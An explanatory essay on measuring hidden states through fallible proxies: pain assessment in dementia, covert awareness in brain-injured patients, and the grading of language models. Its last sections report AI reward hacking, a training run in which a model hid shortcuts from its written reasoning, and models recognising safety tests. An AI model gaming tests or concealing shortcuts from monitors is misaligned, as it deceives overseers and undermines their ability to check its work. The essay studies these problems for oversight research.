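This is better evidence than another correlation between scales. The stronger drugs could have reduced agitation by making people drowsy, but most treated residents received only paracetamol, which is not a sedative. The lack of a placebo is a more serious weakness because agitation scores rely on staff reports. Staff who knew a resident was on a new treatment may have seen an improvement that wasn't there, as the owners of lame dogs did.

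The trial shows that untreated pain probably contributes to agitation in nursing homes, but it does not show which residents were in pain or whether any scale could have identified them. To test a scale or an app, researchers would score every resident, then give half of them paracetamol and half a placebo without telling the staff who got which. Paracetamol should help residents with high scores much more than those with low scores if the score measures pain, but its benefit should depend little on the score if the score mostly measures distress. A resident whose pain needs something stronger than paracetamol would still be mistaken for a false alarm.

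### Whether the app changes care

In 2021 Babicova and colleagues noted that no published study had evaluated the app's effect on clinical outcomes. More recent evidence is still weak. Nyangu, Dunham and colleagues (2025), in *Care professionals’ perceptions of the use of PainChek®*, surveyed 28 staff in Scottish care homes about their views of the app, which doesn't show whether residents are better off. *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress* evaluated a programme that combined the app with a workshop, a laundry room for residents and more time outdoors, so its results don't isolate the app's effect.

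PainChek, the company that makes the app, reports that severe pain fell by 67% and distress incidents by 41% at Dovehaven, a British care group that completed more than 165,000 assessments in the second half of 2024. It also reports that the share of residents with an as-needed prescription for benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, fell from over 20% to 2.8%.

The fall in severe pain is the least convincing of these results because it was measured with the app. If staff began routinely assessing all residents instead of only those who seemed to be suffering, the share with severe pain would fall even if nobody felt better. The prescription figures are more convincing because they come from separate records. But the company describes no comparison group, and a home that adopts a pain app may well be reviewing its use of sedatives at the same time. A fairer trial would randomise homes to the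 app or a paper scale, give both groups the same training and treatment plan, and compare prescriptions, falls and hospital admissions, none of which depend on the app's score.

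## Unresponsive patients: looking for awareness in brain signals

People with advanced dementia can still groan or pull away, but a severe brain injury can leave someone unable to make any deliberate movement. Doctors must then judge whether the patient is aware of anything, and the family may have to decide whether to continue life support. Researchers try to detect awareness by giving the patient a command and checking whether brain activity changes in response.

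### The bedside examination

The usual bedside standard is the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised (CRS-R). An examiner works through 23 items covering hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The lowest items in each group are reflexes and the highest require thought. Scores run from 0 to 23, but the diagnosis depends on which behaviours the examiner sees:

| Diagnosis | Typical behaviour |
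|---|---|
| Coma | Eyes stay closed, no purposeful response |
| Vegetative state | Eyes open, but only reflexes |
| Minimally conscious, "minus" | Some sign of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes, but no response to commands |
| Minimally conscious, "plus" | Follows commands or says intelligible words |
| Emerged | Uses common objects correctly or answers simple yes-or-no questions |

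In *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, Schnakers and colleagues (2009) studied 44 patients whose care teams had agreed they were vegetative. Using a single examination with the CRS-R scale, they found signs of awareness in 18 of them (41%).

A single examination may still come at a bad moment for the patient. In *Coma recovery scale-r*, Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015) followed 19 patients for 13 weeks and found higher scores in the morning than in the afternoon. Some researchers therefore examine each patient at least five times over three days. *Sustained Axonal Degeneration in Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness* accepted a diagnosis only if all five examinations supported it.

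Repeating examinations helps when a patient's responsiveness fluctuates, much as adding raters helps with random label noise, but it can't help a patient who never manages to move. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* (2014) describes a patient who appeared vegetative in 21 examinations over two years, yet whose brain responded to commands in both a scanner and an EEG test. Examiners can agree almost perfectly on the wrong diagnosis for such a patient.

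### Following a command without moving

In 2006, Owen and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which maps blood flow in the brain, to scan a young woman who had been in a vegetative state for months. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Each task activated the same regions as in healthy volunteers. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) reports that volunteers who heard the same keywords without instructions to imagine anything did not show these patterns, so the words alone probably didn't produce them.

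EEG is cheaper and works at the bedside. The version that Claassen's group at Columbia University developed for intensive care has four steps:

1. The patient repeatedly hears instructions to keep opening and closing a hand, or to stop.
2. Software measures the strength of the brain waves at different frequencies after each instruction.
3. A classifier learns from some of the patient's recordings which pattern followed which instruction, then guesses the instruction for the others.
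4. The result is positive if the guesses are better than chance, with a p-value below 0.05.

The training labels are certain because the researchers know which instruction they played. The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate, because if it reliably does better than guessing, the recordings must differ between the two instructions. The difference may come from the patient trying to obey, but it could also come from a tense muscle or an automatic reaction to the words.

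Cognitive motor dissociation means that the brain responds to a command but the body does not. Experts surveyed for *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) preferred the term "covert awareness". That term goes a step beyond the evidence, because a brain response to a command is not direct proof of conscious experience (Wang, Xue and Di, *From detection to decision*, 2026).

### Patients who could obey but failed the brain test

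Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results for 353 adults at six specialist centres. Each patient had a CRS-R examination and, within a week of it, an fMRI test, an EEG test or both. The table shows how many passed at least one:

| Brain tests given | Patients with no visible response to commands | Patients with a visible response |
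|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Across the centres, a quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands followed them in the scanner or on EEG. The centres recruited and tested people differently, and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%, so the overall figure is not an estimate for all such patients.

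The right-hand column is better evidence of the test's quality, because these patients were known to be aware: examiners had seen them respond to commands or heard them speak. Yet 69 of the 112 (62%) failed the test. Healthy volunteers are also known to be aware, and 70–100% of them passed in the centres' earlier studies, which had 5 to 16 volunteers each. A developer who tested only volunteers would therefore badly underestimate how many aware patients the test misses.

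Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. The brain tests require a patient to remember an instruction and concentrate for minutes, whereas squeezing a hand takes a moment. Awareness also fluctuates, and the centres set strict criteria to avoid false positives. Someone whose injury has destroyed their understanding of language may be awake and in pain but fail every test that depends on commands.

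The 38% pass rate allows a rough estimate of how many of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands. If $f$ is the share of patients who pass without following, then

$$\text{share able to follow}=\frac{0.249-f}{0.384-f}$$

With no false positives, the estimate is 65%. It falls to 52% if $f$ is 10%, and to 27% if $f$ is 20%. The formula assumes that patients who follow commands only in their heads pass as often as those who also move. This is a guess, since the first group's injuries may be more severe. Still, the true figure could be far above 25%, though the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

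The two brain tests also barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.02 to 0.04). Low sensitivity explains some of this. If half the patients could follow commands, and each test independently detected 38% of them with no false alarms, kappa would be only about 0.24. The rest could come from fluctuating awareness, differences in what the tests measure, or false positives. Chance could also explain part of it, since only 122 patients had both tests.

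### The dispute over false positives

In 2011, Cruse and colleagues reported that EEG had shown 3 of 16 vegetative patients imagining hand and toe movements on command. They shared their data with critics, and in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013), Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support this finding.

The commands had come in blocks, with a run of "hand" followed by a run of "toe". Muscle tension and alertness drift over minutes, so recordings within a block resemble one another whatever the patient is thinking. A classifier can use this resemblance to tell neighbouring blocks apart. In two of the three patients, its accuracy fell to chance or below when it compared blocks further apart in time. The original analysis had also treated every trial as independent, which exaggerated the statistical significance.

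After Goldfine and colleagues allowed for the blocks, one patient still passed, with a p-value of 0.029, the lowest possible with four blocks. After a correction for testing many patients, none passed, although the healthy volunteers who had passed before still did. The recordings were therefore not good evidence that the three patients were aware, though this doesn't show that they were unaware.

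Measuring false positives requires people who definitely did not follow a command. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012) describes studies in which volunteers heard the instructions but were told not to obey them. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, 2026) applies ten published EEG analyses to recordings made without any commands, as if commands had been given at set times, so every positive result was false.

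Three of the ten analyses classified 14–23% of 974 hospital EEG patients as positive, with similar results in 730 new patients. The other seven classified at most 6.9% as positive, including Claassen's, which classified 6.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second as positive. Repeated runs made the problem much worse. With one of the three weaker analyses, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

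The 23% rate came from an earlier analysis by Goldfine's own group, which had treated several measurements from the same command as independent. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, and false positives fell to 0.8% in the new patients. The corrected analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. So strict control of false positives doesn't always mean losing most true positives, though these stroke patients were awake and cooperative.

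Cruse's 2011 method produced few false positives in the same experiment. This does not settle the old dispute in the method's favour, because most of the recordings came from ordinary EEG patients, who may have had less muscle interference. Gorenshtein and colleagues also used the interpretation that gave the fewest positives where a published description was ambiguous. Recordings without commands can't be used to test whether a brain reacts differently to the words "keep" and "stop" when the patient has no intention of obeying.

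### Recovery a year later

A later outcome can indirectly confirm a finding, as it does for infants' movements. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) tested 104 unresponsive patients in one intensive care unit. EEG detected a response to commands in 16 of them at a median of four days after injury.

| Outcome | Response on EEG | No response on EEG |
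|---|---|---|
| Followed commands before leaving hospital | 8 of 16 (50%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
| Could function independently for eight hours at 12 months | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The odds of independence at 12 months were 4.6 times as high in the group with a response as in the group without one (95% interval 1.2 to 17.1). Such a difference would be unlikely if the positive results were just noise. However, 12 of the 19 patients who regained independence had tested negative, so the test would be a poor way to predict who will recover.

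The result is also weaker evidence of awareness than of prognosis. A less damaged brain may process speech better and recover better, even if the patient was not conscious on the day of the test. A poor outcome also doesn't show that a positive result was false, since an aware patient can die of an infection. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* reports that about a third of the patients in each group died. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient's death can't show whether they were right.

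Evidence from other studies is mixed, and McDonough notes that some found no link between covert awareness and recovery. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) used light to measure blood oxygen in the brain and detected responses in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. Patients with a response had about three times the odds of following commands within a week, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.7 to 15.8, so the study was too small to show whether the two are linked.

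### Movements too small to see

Some apparently unresponsive patients may be moving slightly. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) developed SeeMe, a program that tracks individual pores on the face to within about 0.2 mm. Patients heard "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile" ten times per video. SeeMe counted a video as positive if the relevant part of the face moved after at least three of the ten commands.

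Of 36 patients with usable videos of the eyes, SeeMe detected eye-opening in 30 and clinicians in 25. On average, SeeMe detected it 4.1 days earlier. But clinicians counted patients who opened their eyes spontaneously or to speech, which a patient can do without understanding a command. The comparison for mouth movements is closer to a test of awareness, because the clinicians were looking for patients who followed commands. SeeMe was 8.3 days earlier on average, but that figure comes from only seven patients.

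To check whether patients understood the words, Cheng and colleagues trained a second program to identify each command from the movement that followed it. The program was right for 81% of eye commands, 47% of smile commands and 37% of tongue commands, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three. Its overall accuracy was 65%, but eye commands made up about 58% of the usable videos, so always answering "eyes" would have been right 58% of the time if the test had the same mix. These results are weak evidence that patients were responding to the meaning of the command.

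Repeated testing could produce false positives here as well. Suppose a patient's eyes happen to move after one command in ten. The chance of three or more movements in a ten-command video is then about 7%. Patients had roughly seven usable eye videos on average, and over seven videos the chance of at least one positive is 40%. Scoring videos of the same patients with the sound switched off would show how often this happens.

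SeeMe found responses in five patients who never followed a command for clinicians during the study. Three of them regained consciousness before leaving hospital, which is consistent with SeeMe having detected their awareness early. The other two did not, and Cheng and colleagues accept that their responses may have been false positives.

### What a negative result can decide

McDonough cites research suggesting that 70% of deaths in intensive care from traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days. A test that seemed to show an absence of awareness could easily influence that decision. Suppose a test detects 38% of patients who can follow commands and wrongly flags 5% of those who can't:

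| Probability before the test that the patient can follow commands | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 39% |
| 10% | 46% | 7% |

A negative result barely changes the probability that a patient is aware, so it is a poor reason to stop treatment. Cruse and colleagues called such results "entirely inconclusive", a slight exaggeration. David Fischer, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told McDonough that when families ask whether a patient knows they are there, he tells them he doesn't know.

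A positive result is more informative, but the second row shows that it can still be wrong more often than right if awareness was unlikely beforehand. It may still justify explaining procedures to the patient, treating possible pain and reconsidering rehabilitation, which often excludes unresponsive people, because these steps do little harm if the result is false. Continuing life support for months is a more serious decision, because a positive result doesn't show how much the patient understands or whether they would want to keep living that way. Researchers have tried asking patients questions by having them imagine tennis for "yes" and their home for "no", but this has rarely worked.

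Testing again makes sense for a patient whose awareness fluctuates, provided the hospital decides beforehand how many tests it will allow and sets a stricter threshold for a positive result to account for the repeated tests. Otherwise, if a family asks for another test after each negative result, one will probably come back positive eventually, even if the patient is not aware.

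## Language models graded by fallible judges: what carries over and what does not

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from grades. People compare several answers to the same question and choose the best one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes another language model does the grading instead. Either way, the grader may be unable to check the answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably declare safe to run.

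When fallible judges grade a language model's answers, their grades are proxy labels, like a vet's opinion of which leg hurts. Developers can measure how often the judges agree, but not how often they are right, and the judges' mistakes become part of the model's training.

### A strong model with a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, wanted to know what happens when people train a model more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small language model teach a large one:

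1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy on new questions.
2. The small model labelled a further set of questions, making its usual mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large one the badly taught student had closed. They call this the performance gap recovered (PGR):

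$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 70% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling copy 90%, the student has recovered 5 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 25%. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

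| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
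| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on text without labels |

Student models nearly always did better than their teachers, even though the training rewarded them for matching the teacher. This is probably because a large model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. But the result was worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. The "correct" answers in that task were people's own choices, so a perfect score would only mean that the student could predict what people like.

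### When the student copies the mistakes

A student model can avoid copying its teacher's mistakes if they follow no pattern it can easily learn, much as random noise in a panel's labels averages out. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern are more dangerous because they are easy to imitate. An example would be a teacher that always mistook soreness in the left hind leg for soreness in the left front, as most vets did in the lunge videos.

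Burns and colleagues looked for copying by counting how often the student gave the same answer as its teacher. In many cases, the two agreed more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the teacher's mistakes. Longer training could make this worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. With unlimited examples, a student trained simply to match the teacher's labels should reproduce them exactly, and its PGR would be 0.

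The researchers reduced the copying by changing the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicted the label, while still rewarding it for matching the labels. On the language questions, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Invented figures for two students with those PGRs show how the improvement could look to a developer. Both answer 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the teacher got 70 right, and the ceiling is 90%:

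| | Ordinary student | Student rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's correct answers repeated | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Teacher's mistakes repeated | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Agreement with the teacher | 85% | 76% |
| True accuracy | 75% | 86% |
| PGR | 25% | 80% |

A developer who had only the teacher's labels would choose the ordinary student, because it agrees with those labels more often. In the first section's example, a model that copied a faulty reference standard likewise scored higher than a perfect model.

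Rewarding confidence helps only if the student's own answers are better than the labels. On some datasets it made little difference or lowered accuracy, for example when the student was not much larger than the teacher. If a model had learned a common misconception from its training data, rewarding its confidence would presumably entrench the misconception.

Larger student models repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be too easy. A future model will have been trained on a lot of text about how people think, so human mistakes may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's mistakes. The large models had also been trained on plenty of human text showing how to do these tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

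### Later tests of weak teachers

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that this method often left the student worse than its teachers when the data differed from what the models had learned from. They got better results by using several teachers and letting the program learn during training how much weight to give each. The program gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and beat the alternatives by over 30% on the unfamiliar data. Like weighting cow observers by their estimated errors, this can't correct a mistake that every teacher makes.

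Theoretical work also attributes much of a student's failure to its teacher. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher needs to be accurate and realistically confident, and training should stop before the student fits the labels too closely. The paper also proves that for some tasks, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer would need some reason to believe those assumptions before treating disagreement as a good sign, since a student that has simply gone wrong also disagrees with its teacher.

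*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. This seems sensible, but it is hardest to do for questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Training only on the questions people can check

Developers can also avoid bad labels by training a model on easy questions, which people grade reliably, and hoping it also does well on hard ones. The horse researchers did something similar when they trained a network on clear pain and tested it on subtle pain.

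Whether training on easy problems prepares a language model for hard ones depends partly on what makes the problems hard. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones, measuring size by the number of points and connections in a diagram of each problem. Every training method except plain imitation of example answers improved results on the larger problems, in line with earlier work from 2024. But when the researchers wrote the same kind of problem in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative, and they needed special two-stage training to get much transfer. A model may therefore cope with a larger version of a familiar problem but fail on one of the same size written in an unfamiliar form.

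*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, estimated from how well language models did on them. The researchers trained models on one level and tested them on others. The further apart the two levels were, the less the training helped, whether the models were trained on the easier or the harder questions. This held for models of different sizes and from different developers.

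These results support training on questions slightly easier than the ones that matter, but they give little reason to expect that training on school problems will prepare a model for research. A developer also can't use them to work out how much harder the uncheckable questions are, because estimating difficulty from models' results requires knowing which answers were right.

Training on a narrow range of difficulty seems to be a disadvantage, even when all the answers are reliable. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. The researchers trained some students only on primary-school arithmetic and others only on very hard mathematics. Both groups generally did worse than students trained on a mixture. But the problems came from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only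 reason.

*MetaLint* (2025) trained a small model to find easily detected faults in computer code, then tested it on harder faults that people had collected by hand. Each training example included a written rule describing the fault to look for. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with a general request to find problems in place of each rule, detected none of the harder faults. A fault counted only if it was of the right kind, so this model may have noticed something wrong without getting credit. Still, the model trained with rules seems to have learned to apply a written rule rather than to recognise bad code in general. That skill is useful for work with explicit standards, but it helps less with judging whether an explanation is misleading, since nobody has written a complete rule for that.

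### When a model may replace a human grader

Developers who use one language model to grade another need to know whether it grades as well as a person. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for this. It is closely related to the equivalence test for seizure detectors:

1. Several people and the model label the same sample of items.
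2. The researchers set one person aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the labels of the remaining people.
3. They test whether the model does at least as well as that person, after an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
4. They repeat this for every person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that a model could sometimes replace human graders. The wording of the instructions also affected how well a model graded. The six models are long out of date, but their test doesn't depend on a particular model.

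It does require the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. For each item, a computer repeatedly draws a few human labels at random and swaps one of them for the model's. This creates many pairs of panels, one all human and one mixed. The model passes if the labels in the mixed panels agree with each other about as well as those in the human panels, within a margin. Passing requires evidence that the model is not worse, so a small sample should make passing harder, unlike in the seizure study by Hogan and colleagues.

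About 100 items are often enough for the new test. In simulations where the researchers knew whether the model was better or worse than the people, it made the right decision more often than existing tests. With real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. A developer therefore has to test a grader on each new kind of work rather than rely on a pass from another.

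As with the seizure test, a pass means only that the model reproduces the judgments the human graders share, which may include their mistakes. A model might fail for rejecting convincing but wrong answers that all the graders had accepted.

A pass also applies only to answers like those in the sample. If a grader wrongly accepts an unusual kind of answer that makes up only 1 in 100 ordinary answers, the fault will barely affect the test result. But a model trained to score well with that grader may learn to write that kind of answer nearly every time. An unchanged grader can therefore be as good as a person during the test and much worse a month into training.

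### A patient does not learn to satisfy the scale

Each round of training changes a language model in whatever direction improves its grade, whether or not its work improves. Pain scales do not normally face this problem. A horse may keep its face still when someone approaches the stall, but nobody trains it over thousands of rounds to lower its grimace score.

Reward hacking is developers' term for a model getting a good grade through a shortcut, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. Reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer can catch this, because they often mention the shortcut there. That reasoning is a sign, like a horse's flattened ears, but it stops being reliable if training rewards or penalizes what the model writes there.

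In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally let a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

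If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of the run the figures would be roughly these:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Judged by how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts, the run would have seemed to improve greatly, even though the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The closest medical parallel is giving sucrose to newborns, if it calms a baby's face without reducing the pain.

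One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and the model might have taken more shortcuts by the end even without the penalty. There is better evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the start. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

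The reasoning may become less informative even without the penalty. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A model that needs to write less has fewer chances to reveal a shortcut, even if nobody has trained it to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

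### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a newborn whose heel is pricked for a study, a language model often detects that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, tested whether an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves as intended. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to the Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a simulated workplace, such as unrealistic data, can reveal that it is a test.

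The 96% does not measure deception, because a model might consider that something is a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. But good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. When horses hide discomfort from people, researchers can leave a camera running in the stall. The equivalent for a language model is to watch it during real work, which several developers do, but by then a serious mistake may already have done harm.

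The Institute's researchers think this kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let someone catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This would be good news if the finding is based on what the models did on tasks that looked like real work. If it is based on what the models wrote about their own conduct, we can't tell whether they cheat less or hide it better.

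### What researchers can do to a model but not to a patient

In other respects, a language model is much easier to study than a horse. Researchers can copy it exactly and give the copies tasks that differ in one detail. For example, they might give 1,000 copies an assignment and another 1,000 the same assignment with a hint that someone is testing them. If 5% of the hinted copies take a shortcut and 20% of the others do, the hint almost certainly caused the difference. The films of horses with and without a pressure cuff made nearly the same comparison, but no horse can be in both conditions at once.

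Burns and colleagues also relied on copying. They trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well the model could have done, but a vet can't be copied and trained in this way.

Copies of a model do not provide independent opinions. Asking 1,000 copies whether a proof is correct is like asking one vet about the same horse 1,000 times. Repetition averages out chance variation in the answers, but any mistake built into the model appears in nearly every copy. Removing one hint of the test from one group of copies may leave other hints, so copies in both groups might still detect the test.

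Researchers can also look inside the model. At each step it represents its task as a long list of numbers, which people can't read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn such a list into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the list from the description alone. The two copies improve together, because a description that leaves out something important produces a poor reconstruction. When the team used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had written nothing about being tested. Other methods supported these findings.

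This resembles the search for awareness in patients who can't move, and the readings are similarly open to misinterpretation. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true ones. A description could carry the necessary information in misleading words, and detecting that would take another method.

The team also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the right answer was known. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with the model. Agents with access to the tool's descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the fault. Like lameness induced by tightening a bolt against a horse's sole, a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself in ordinary training.

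Lindsey writes that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Training models to produce harmless-looking descriptions could also make those descriptions unreliable as evidence, as Google's penalty did with the written reasoning. It is safest to keep the descriptions out of training and use them only for checking.

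### Answers that someone can check later

The comparison with medicine may make the problem look worse than it is. Nobody will ever observe how much a horse's leg hurt, whereas many of the questions people put to language models have an answer that someone can look up, calculate or wait for. The objection is right about a large share of the work:

| Task | When someone can check the answer | What the check can miss |
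|---|---|---|
| A chess puzzle | At once | Very little |
| A proof in a form that a computer can verify | At once | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| A program that comes with tests | At once | Faults that the tests don't cover, and shortcuts that only satisfy the tests |
| A forecast | After the event | Whether one correct forecast was luck |
| A long program that should be safe and do what the user wanted | Only partly | Behaviour in situations that nobody tried |
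| A model's good behaviour when it does not suspect a test | Only partly | Cases that nobody observed |

For the first few tasks, developers can train on the result of the check instead of a grader's opinion. Forecasts are more like the infants' movements, because the answer is reliable but arrives late, and acting on a forecast can change what happens. Programs are harder to classify. A test gives a definite result, but passing it is only a sign that the program works, and a model can take shortcuts that pass the test without making the program work.

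The objection is weakest for the bottom two rows, which include much of what people most want to know about a powerful model. Unlike pain, which is private, a program deleting someone's files in an unusual situation can be observed. The difficulty is that there are too many situations to try, and a reviewer may not understand the program well enough to guess which ones matter.

Experiments on weak teachers and easy questions can't fill that gap by themselves. Researchers need correct answers to calculate how much of the performance gap a student recovered, so they have to run these experiments on tasks where someone can supply those answers. Using the same training for tasks nobody can check assumes it works equally well there, just as testing a pain app on people who can talk assumes it works for those who can't.

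Developers can test part of that assumption by examining a few cases far more thoroughly than an ordinary grader could. If a team of specialists spent a week on each of 50 programs that the grader had approved in minutes, the share in which they found serious faults would give a minimum for the grader's error rate on similar programs, since the specialists could miss some faults too.
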